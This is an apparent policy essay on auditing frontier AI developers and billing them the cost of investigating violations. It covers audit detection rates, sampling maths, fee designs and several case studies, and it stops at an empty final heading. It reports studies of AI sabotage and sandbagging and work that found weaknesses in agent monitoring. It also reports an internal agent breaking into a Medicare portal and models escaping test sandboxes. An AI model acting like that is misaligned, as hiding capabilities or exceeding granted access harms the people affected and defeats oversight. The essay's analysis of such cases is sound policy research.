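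Checking controls means finding out whether a safeguard exists and works. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders who test only the model cannot see problems like these, because they lie in the systems and habits around it. That is surely right, but nobody knows how many weaknesses the researcher missed. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to plant weaknesses and count how many a tester finds.

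It is harder to check that a developer tested its model honestly than that it ran tests at all. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A researcher carried out ten small AI safety projects honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. The 25 auditors had the complete record of each project, help from AI and permission to run their own experiments. In 104 audits, each limited to 90 minutes of active work, they fully identified a planted fault in only 17 per cent of the cases where they could have found one. Sixteen of the 33 faults were missed by every auditor who could have found them.

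The auditors were somewhat better at telling that something was wrong. Flagging every record they thought at least 54 per cent likely to be sabotaged would have caught 51 per cent of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the honest ones. A lower threshold would have caught 82 per cent of the sabotaged records but wrongly flagged 73 per cent of the honest ones.

About half the records in the study were sabotaged, and real misconduct is presumably much rarer. If 10 in every 100 records were sabotaged, the stricter rule would flag 33, of which only about five would actually be sabotaged. A regulator could use such flags to decide where to look next, but could not reasonably bill a developer on the basis of a single flag.

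An audit lasting months should do better than one lasting 90 minutes, and more auditors would help too. Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for partly identifying a fault, and on that scale the average score rose from 22 per cent for one auditor to 34 per cent for the best findings of two. AI auditors could provide cheap second opinions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the faults, although it could not run experiments, and different AI models found different things.

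A second opinion is worth less if both auditors have the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models a company's own team auditing an AI agent with the help of a second agent from the same model family. The modelled audit finds only 5.9 per cent of the faults that it could in principle see. This figure depends on assumed numbers, including how many blind spots the agents share, so it does not predict what a real audit would find. The underlying point is still sound, and an auditor of OpenAI would be wise not to rely entirely on OpenAI's models.

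### How many items an auditor has to check

An auditor can rarely examine everything, so the detection probability also depends on the sample size. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) calculate this effect in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes that auditors pick pieces of a developer's research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. A team that cannot explain its own work fails the audit. The same calculation applies to any large set of items, such as test records or release approvals.

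Suppose a quarter of the items are faulty. The chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 0.75, and the chance that 17 checks all find nothing is 0.75 multiplied by itself 17 times, or a little under 1 per cent. So 17 checks find at least one fault with a probability of about 99 per cent. In general, if a share p of items is faulty and a check notices a fault with probability q, an auditor who wants to be 99 per cent sure of finding at least one needs

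n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − pq)

checks, rounded up.

| Share of items that are faulty | Checks needed if each notices every fault | Checks needed if each misses half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 35 |
| 5% | 90 | 182 |
| 1% | 459 | 919 |

A rare failure therefore costs much more to find than a widespread one. If a check takes $2,000 of staff time, 17 checks cost $34,000 and 919 cost about $1.8 million. More checks also produce more false alarms. If an auditor wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound items, 459 checks in the 1 per cent case would turn up four or five real faults and about nine false ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

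Bodkin and colleagues assume that the auditor chooses items at random and that faults occur independently of each other. The second assumption often fails when a developer is hiding something. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer's method of concealment defeats every check the auditor uses. Then adding more checks of the same kind cannot raise the probability of detection above 50 per cent, because they would all fail for the same reason. The auditor needs a different kind of check, such as an interview with an employee or a record that the developer does not control.

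Sampling also works badly when the set is small and a single fault matters. If a framework contains 50 promises and the developer has broken one, an auditor who checks 25 at random has only a 50% chance of checking the broken one. An auditor of a frontier developer should probably check every important promise and use sampling for the thousands of routine records. When faults are rare, Bodkin and colleagues recommend also looking for warning signs, such as code that changed a lot with little human review.

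### How detectable each type of violation is

A regulator can expect to notice nearly every missing filing without much help from an audit. Zhu retrieved all but three of the framework versions he knew existed, using public sources. For confidential filings, the regulator only needs to check whether each one arrived by its due date.

An audit's chance of detecting a false statement depends largely on what the developer claimed. An auditor can rerun a named test on the model and compare the result with the published result, as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do from the second level upwards. Liu and Yang's results suggest that the detection probability could be high when a claim is this specific and the discrepancy is large. A misleading account of how carefully the company investigated a danger is more like the sabotaged research in Shenoy and colleagues' study, where auditors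 flagged about half the bad records and a third of the good ones. At those rates, a violator is only 20 percentage points more likely to be flagged than an honest developer, so even a large charge would deter little.

Failure to follow the framework falls between these two cases. An auditor with full access to the logs should usually be able to tell whether the developer ran a specific test it promised, but if the promise was vague, the auditor has to judge the quality of the work. No experiment has measured how often auditors detect either kind of broken promise at a real AI developer.

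Hiding capabilities is the hardest violation to prove. In the British sandbagging test, the auditors at first accused every harmless model of hiding capabilities, so their accusations would have given a court no reason to think a developer guilty. They did better once they could train the models, which is a strong argument for letting auditors do so. But training helped them bring out hidden capabilities more than it helped them identify which models had been hiding them.

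There seems to be no comparable test for unreported incidents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows some of the difficulty, even though that incident was already known. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor looking for an unreported incident would have to search the same kind of records without knowing the date, the model or whether an incident had happened at all.

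### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues give the only estimates for whole audits of frontier developers, which they stress are very uncertain. They put a first-level audit at $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year. The hypothetical $5 million audit in the earlier examples therefore belongs with the levels they consider not yet feasible. An audit that is feasible today would probably cost much less.

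The recorded staff time supports the same conclusion. METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks, and the OpenAI investigation took 18 person-days on site. The British sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or about six weeks of one person's time, and had prepared many of its methods beforehand. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, those 240 hours would cost $48,000, so salaries alone would not bring any of these exercises near $1 million.

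Computing costs vary much more. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that it costs between $200 and $400 for an AI auditor to check 500 test questions for errors, though this checks the test rather than a developer. One set of experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of automated audits of models' behaviour, cost about $160,000, including judging how realistic the audits were. The OpenAI investigation used more than twice that in computing credits.

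These figures weaken the case for relying on a cost charge alone. In the earlier illustrative case, a $1 million fine and a $5 million charge made a violation $1.68 million more expensive on average. With the same fine and probabilities but a $500,000 charge, in the middle of the range for a first-level audit, the increase is only $420,000. If AI makes audits cheaper, the charge will shrink further, perhaps just as auditors get better at finding violations. Brundage and colleagues think that savings from automation could disappear if auditors spend more on computing to keep up with more dangerous models. If the savings last, legislators will have to raise the fine to keep the total penalty from falling.

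## What has been caught, missed and disputed so far

Researchers who plant flaws know what there is to find, but nobody knows that about a real developer, and few real cases are on record. Government regulators did not find the problem in any of the cases below that involve an AI developer. Watchdog groups found two of the problems by reading the companies' own documents, an evaluator to whom the developer had given access found another, and OpenAI found the last one itself.

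### OpenAI's missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ranks models by the harm they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. The group interprets the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

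OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In a safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in the model, but that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests that approximate it.

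The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its new model lacked the ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

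Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer may write whatever plan it likes and change it at any time, as long as it follows the current version and describes it honestly. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence in question a week earlier. That makes carelessness more likely than a calculated breach, although a company might hesitate to narrow a safeguard publicly just before releasing its riskiest model.

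California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, would not tell Nolan in February whether the office was investigating. A watchdog's accusation does not oblige a developer to pay anything, and it would not have led to a cost charge either, because such a charge requires a finding of violation.

A few months before, another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, had made a similar accusation against Elon Musk's company xAI. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon broke it by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the policy was only a voluntary promise and xAI had nothing at stake legally.

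### New York City's missing bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent audit of each tool every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit checks whether the tool favours people of one sex or race.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers and student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The title refers to the fact that nobody outside a company can tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool that the law covers.

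The employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides the others. Suppose a manager considers a software score, a CV and an interview. The law covers the software if the score counts most, but not if the interview does. An investigator would have to find out how much weight the manager actually gave each one.

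In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. His auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The review also criticised the department's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

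The city caught about 6 per cent of the violations if all 17 were real, and about 12 per cent if only half were. Both figures are probably too high, because they leave out violations that the state's auditors also missed. In the earlier illustrative case, a violator faced a $1 million fine and a $5 million charge, and 60 per cent of findings survived a challenge. If the probability of detection were 6 per cent, the violator would pay $216,000 on average (6 per cent of 60 per cent of $6 million).

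These results are worse than they look, because an unpublished audit should be one of the easiest violations to spot. But a regulator can notice a missing filing only if it knows who has to file. New York State and Illinois will more easily know which frontier developers have to file, because there are few of them, the thresholds for computing power and revenue are much clearer than "substantially assist", and each developer must file a disclosure statement.

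DiNapoli's review, like the re-checks in Gujarat, measured how much the first reviewers had missed. States could check their AI regulators' work the same way.

The city's department has committed to most of the review's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper told employers they may face stricter enforcement. The Comptroller does not fine employers, so his review alone cost the 32 companies nothing.

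### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began helping with the research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE quotes the report as saying Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

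Anthropic had let METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

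The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody could therefore prove Anthropic's number wrong. A more reasonable complaint is that Anthropic published its conclusion but left out its own admission that the opposite was plausible.

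That probably did not violate any law in force. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, and the company had disclosed that its confidence had fallen. The New York and Illinois acts had not taken effect.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold.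 It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This was METR's second such disagreement with Anthropic in a year. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR cannot fine or bill anyone, yet Anthropic changed its public position after METR saw the private evidence. But Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, and a developer that admits no outside evaluators will never receive such a finding. If a state charged developers for problems that invited evaluators found, developers would have a reason to stop inviting them.

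### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

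| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
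| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which explains some of the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the security team already had a record of the incident. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), though his own government accounted for the last nine days.

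No AI safety law appears to have made the delay a violation. Australia plans to introduce dedicated legislation in 2027. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, but the Medicare breach, like the Hugging Face break-in, probably falls outside that narrow category. If the duty had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had until 27 August to report it to California, with no duty under SB 53 to tell Australia. Computer crime laws may apply to the break-in, but they punish the intrusion, not the delay in telling the victim.

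KQED also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model escaped its test environment. Other developers may have had no such escapes, or may not have disclosed them. By August OpenAI was asking California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

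The most thorough study of how SB 53 is working is *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), written by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's acceleration illustrate these three weaknesses quite closely.

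The Carnegie study's contributors also show how small this field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. A regulator will often have to hire investigators who used to work for the developers or may soon do so.

### How these disputes would affect a cost charge

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework required and whether the model had long-range autonomy. Lawyers could settle the first question mostly by reading the framework. The second would cost far more to answer because it would take technical experts and computing power, and the results might still be inconclusive. Suppose California spent $100,000 on the wording and $1.5 million on testing the model. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, the model's autonomy would be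 irrelevant, and OpenAI could argue that it owed only $100,000 because the tests had been unnecessary. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on the tests, and OpenAI's lawyers would challenge them. A state in this position should try to get a ruling on the wording before it pays for any tests.

A cost charge could also give developers a reason to write clear commitments, because vague wording takes longer to investigate and a developer that wrote it and then lost would receive a larger bill. But developers could avoid a bill more easily by promising less, and Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes to published frameworks already weakened or removed a commitment. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and if legislators adopted the same rule for frameworks, more findings would survive a challenge. The rule would not stop developers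 from promising less, so it would work best alongside minimum content that every framework must include.

The public usually pays to find out whether a law applies to a developer. If a city spent $5,000 auditing each of 100 employers and found that 40 used a covered tool and 20 of those had broken the law, charging the violators for their audits would recover $100,000 of the $500,000 spent. If employers first had to declare whether they used such a tool, and all answered honestly, the city could audit only the 40 and recover half its costs. Some would lie, so the city would still have to check a sample of those that claimed to be exempt.

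The same problem could arise in Europe, where the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a company could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. The company might stay outside the act, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or fit its product into a category with lighter duties. For example, it could have a person approve each of a system's outputs and then argue that the system is not autonomous. Most of the paper's evidence comes from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

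None of this would be a violation, so an authority could not bill the company, even after a long investigation. It is also unclear whether the EU's rules would cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, because they generally apply to models that a company has put on the European market or into use there.

Redactions make an investigation more expensive and a finding harder to defend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up, which is partly a safety argument and deserves some weight. But a judge would not take METR's published conclusions on trust, so the state would have to obtain the evidence itself and repeat some of the analysis,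 as with redacted audit reports in Illinois.

METR had access for about 11 weeks. Two state investigators working full time for that long, at a hypothetical $200 an hour, would cost $176,000. If the state could charge that to a developer that had broken the law, the developer would have some reason to hand over the evidence the first time, but only a weak one if it considered the information commercially vital. Giving the regulator a legal right to read everything in private would achieve more, without requiring the developer to publish anything that could help its rivals.

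SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith, which might defeat a claim that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, but the exemption does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. If California proved such a failure, OpenAI could still ask for a smaller cost charge under the reasoning in *Zuckerman*, because it had an arguable defence and believed in it. In the earlier illustrative case, a violation added $1.68 million to a developer's expected costs. If good faith halved the $5 million charge, the added cost would fall to $980,000, slightly too little to deter a developer that could save $1 million by skipping a test.

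Courts could limit this by asking when the developer first wrote down its interpretation. A developer that published its interpretation before the release probably believed it, while one that produced it only after an accusation deserves much less benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's case falls in between because it published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia apparently had not noticed the break-in during the 83 days before OpenAI's email, so without the company's own review the chance of detection might have been close to zero. A heavy penalty for reporting late could persuade the next developer not to look through its old records, or not to report what it finds. A charge for only the cost of proving the violation would at least be small here, because OpenAI's records supply most of the dates and an investigator would have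 little left to establish. It would not cover what Services Australia spent checking and repairing its portal, which is a loss to the victim.

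## How a fee schedule can be designed

New York and Illinois will soon divide the cost of supervision among a few AI developers, but neither state's act gives a formula. A state that also wanted to charge developers for costs after a breach would have to decide which breaches trigger the charge, how large it can be, and what happens to the money during an appeal. Regulators of online platforms and nuclear power stations have already faced several of these choices, and the platform fee was challenged in court.

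### Equal shares, revenue or computing power

A levy split equally among developers is the easiest to calculate and the hardest to dispute. It makes sense if every developer needs about the same amount of supervision. With a $20 million budget and eight developers, each pays $2.5 million, which is half a per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold but a negligible share of Google's revenue.

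Revenue is a fairer measure of what a company can afford, and the regulator needs the figure anyway to decide which companies the law covers. But Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would fall largely on Alphabet and a few other very large companies. A levy on AI revenue alone would lead to disputes over how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. Developers may also count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 million through a cloud company that keeps $20 million, one developer might report $100 million and another $80 million.

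A fee based on computing power would be closer to the purpose of these laws, which use computing power to define a frontier model. Computing power is harder to check than revenue, though cloud companies' records would help. A levy on all the computing a developer uses would charge it more for running more safety tests, but exempting those tests would give developers a reason to label other work as safety testing.

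### The EU's fee for online platforms

The EU divides its levy by number of users. Under its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, the European Commission directly supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them for it. The Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to this group in August 2026 by designating it a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

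The formula comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year, and charges each service a basic fee of

C × (U × T) / (the sum of U × T for all services).

C is the estimated cost, and T is the fraction of the year for which the service was designated. U is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million users and rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* puts ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU at 120 million, which would make U 2.4. For a full year, ChatGPT's basic fee would be 2.4 times that of a service with 50 million users. Designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company, so the fee for 2026 should cover no more than December.

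No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year. If a company's share exceeds that limit, the others pay the excess in proportion to their users. If that puts another company over its limit, the Commission repeats the step until it has charged the whole sum. Suppose three companies' shares of a €60 million budget are €10 million, €20 million and €30 million, but the third company's group made a profit of €20 billion, so it pays only €10 million. If the other two stay within their limits, they divide the remaining €20 million and pay about €16.7 million and €33.3 million in total.

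Under the Digital Services Act's fee cap, a company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta has complained about this, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had already objected to making other services cover the shortfall in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Act* (2023). The objection is even stronger for AI. OpenAI almost certainly made a loss in 2025, so the cap should reduce its 2026 fee to zero. A state that copied this cap could charge the least to the developers that spend the most on new models. A cap based on revenue would protect small companies without exempting large ones that lose money.

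Other parts of the scheme are worth copying. A company that withholds its accounts loses the protection of the cap. The Commission also has to give back what it does not spend, whereas Illinois developers have no right to get unspent fees back. The Commission expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), it will take the €15.7 million surplus into account in its estimate for 2027, lowering the fees it charges in 2026.

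The Commission charged €54.8 million at the end of 2025, an average of roughly €2.3 million for each of the 24 services then on its list, and every company paid on time. The fees do not depend on a company's conduct. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, but the cost of investigating X stayed in the common budget, so other platforms presumably paid most of it.

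### Why a court annulled the fee

TikTok and Meta sued over their bills for 2023. The Commission had estimated their user numbers from data supplied by two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, instead of using the companies' own numbers. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the reported figures, or asked for more information if it doubted them.

The General Court rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). It held that the Commission could apply one method to every company, because companies might be counting users inconsistently and the Commission did not have all their data. Only the relative numbers matter when dividing a fixed sum, so overstating every platform's users by 20 per cent would barely change the bills.

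The Commission lost on procedural grounds because it had put its counting method in an annex to each company's bill. The Digital Services Act requires the method for setting the fee to be in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts on this kind of regulation, and the European Parliament and national governments can object to it. The court annulled TikTok's bill and Meta's bill for Facebook and Instagram on 10 September 2025, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

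TikTok did not get its money back, because the judges kept the annulled bill in force until the Commission corrected the method, for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final. They reasoned that TikTok still owed some fee for 2023, and that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the money to do its job. The sums were small for the companies involved. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

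Nothing seems to have replaced the method yet. The European Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal, so the 12 months have not begun. In mid-2026 the Commission was still using the 2023 regulation to estimate its next round of fees. Brandstätter wrote in August 2026 that companies still had no clear counting method (*EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*). Eleven cases over the fees were pending in March. In the newer ones, companies also challenge the use of group-wide profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

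New York's new office should learn from this and adopt its formula as a formal rule, after taking public comment, before it sends its first bills. If the formula appeared only in the invoices, one developer's lawsuit could put the validity of every bill in doubt.

The fee schedule should also avoid basing each developer's share of the levy on its number of users. A developer whose model runs inside other companies' products may not know how many people use it, and a model used only by the developer's own staff has almost no users. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal would have added nothing to a user-based levy.

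### Paying for hours of scrutiny

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills power companies by the hour, recently at a little over $300, for work on their own plants, such as reviewing a licence application or inspecting a reactor. It recovers most of its other costs, such as the cost of writing rules, through a yearly fee of about $5 million per reactor. Congress requires these two fees to cover nearly the whole budget, apart from some activities that taxpayers fund.

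The hourly fee works partly like a cost charge. A plant with poor safety results gets extra inspections, and the operator pays for them even if the NRC never proves a violation. If the extra work takes 1,000 hours, the bill is about $300,000. An AI regulator with this power could bill OpenAI for the time its own staff spent on an incident like the Medicare breach without first showing that any law covered it. The regulator would avoid many of the disputes over wording and good faith that make a cost charge hard to collect.

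One objection to hourly fees is that a developer would have to pay even for an investigation that cleared it. A regulator could also run up hours with little restraint, so it would need an annual ceiling and an independent review of its timesheets. In 2024, Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for companies designing new kinds of nuclear reactor because it was worried about the burden on them.

The yearly fee has a different weakness, which is that when a reactor closes, the remaining ones have to share the common costs. In 2019 Congress limited how far the fee per reactor could rise. Rising fees would become a problem sooner for AI regulators because they have so few companies to charge. If two of the eight developers merged, equal shares of a $20 million budget would rise from $2.5 million to about $2.9 million.

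The best arrangement for AI is probably a levy based on developers' revenue, with hourly billing for follow-up work after a serious incident. Developers found in violation could also be charged the cost of the investigation.

### What should trigger a cost charge

A law could impose the charge for any breach. That is simple, but even a wrong date on a form would trigger it. Britain's Fee for Intervention requires a material breach, which leaves out trivial faults but also lets the company dispute whether a breach was material.

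Licence contracts often use a numerical threshold instead. A licensee that pays royalties on a patent or software reports its own sales, and the owner can send an accountant to check them. The owner normally pays for the audit, but the licensee pays if it has underpaid by more than a set share, commonly 5 per cent. Suppose the licensee owed $1 million and the audit cost $40,000. If the licensee paid $970,000, it owes the missing $30,000 and the owner pays for the audit. If the licensee paid only $920,000, it owes the missing $80,000 plus $40,000 for the audit.

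This rule exempts small bookkeeping errors and requires no proof of intent. However, near the threshold, one more dollar of underpayment can add $40,000 to the bill. A dishonest licensee can also stay below the threshold by underpaying by 4 per cent. A numerical trigger for AI would cause the same trouble in a case like Anthropic's, where the estimate fell just short of the threshold.

Some of an AI developer's duties produce numbers that could trigger a charge. The closest equivalent to unpaid royalties is unreported computing power. If a developer reports 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations and the cloud company recorded 2.3 × 10²⁶, the developer has left out 13 per cent. The charge could also apply when a filing is 30 days late, or when an auditor reruns a published safety test and the new score is worse by more than the normal variation between runs. The law would have to specify whose test settings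 count, because a model's score can change a good deal with the instructions and tools it gets.

A regulator could also base the charge on the percentage of promises a developer breaks, but that would ignore how serious each breach is. Suppose developers promise to run 50 tests and are charged if they miss more than 5 per cent. A developer that skips three minor tests has missed 6 per cent and is charged, while one that skips only the test of whether its model helps with biological weapons has missed 2 per cent and is not. Legislators could fix this by listing a few critical promises and applying the charge if the developer breaks any of them.

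If an auditor checks 50 of several thousand release records and finds three faulty, the share in the sample is 6 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 per cent. The auditor would have to check many more records before the regulator could fairly send a bill.

A numeric threshold can't determine whether testing was "appropriate" or whether a developer hid a capability. For those violations, the trigger has to be a material breach, and a judge will have to decide what counts as one.

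### How large the bill should be

HSE and the NRC charge for the hours they work, while the FDA has asked Congress for a fixed fee per reinspection. Billing the actual cost is easier to defend in court, because the regulator can show where the money went. It also gives a developer a reason to cooperate, since a shorter investigation costs less. But the developer cannot predict the bill, and its lawyers can dispute every timesheet.

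A fixed tariff might be $20,000 for a missing filing and $500,000 for skipping a promised test. The developer would know the price in advance and would have no timesheets to dispute. But if proving the skipped test cost $100,000, the developer could reasonably call the other $400,000 a penalty, and if it cost $4 million, the public would have to cover the other $3.5 million. A tariff therefore suits breaches that take about the same work to investigate each time, such as late filings, while complicated cases need a bill for the actual cost.

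Charging a multiple of the cost to make up for failed cases would look like a penalty, so legislators should put the extra amount in the fine. Most of the increase for repeat violations also belongs in the fine, but some of it can go in the fee without exceeding the actual cost. For example, the law could charge a first-time violator only for the investigation after the audit, and a repeat violator for the audit too. If the audit cost $500,000 and the investigation $4 million, a first-time violator would pay $4 million and a repeat violator $4.5 million.

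A developer that reports its own violation pays less because there is less to investigate, but it should pay for the full investigation if its report left out something important.

Smaller companies need a cap on what they are charged. A cap of 1 per cent of yearly revenue would limit the charge to $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. A start-up with no revenue, which California's proposed ASSURE Act might cover, would pay nothing under that rule, so the cap could be based on research spending instead. A start-up that spent $100 million a year on research would then pay at most $1 million towards a $4 million investigation. Taxpayers should cover the remaining $3 million, because the EU's method of passing the shortfall to other companies would make compliant developers pay for a rival's breach.

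### When the developer has to pay

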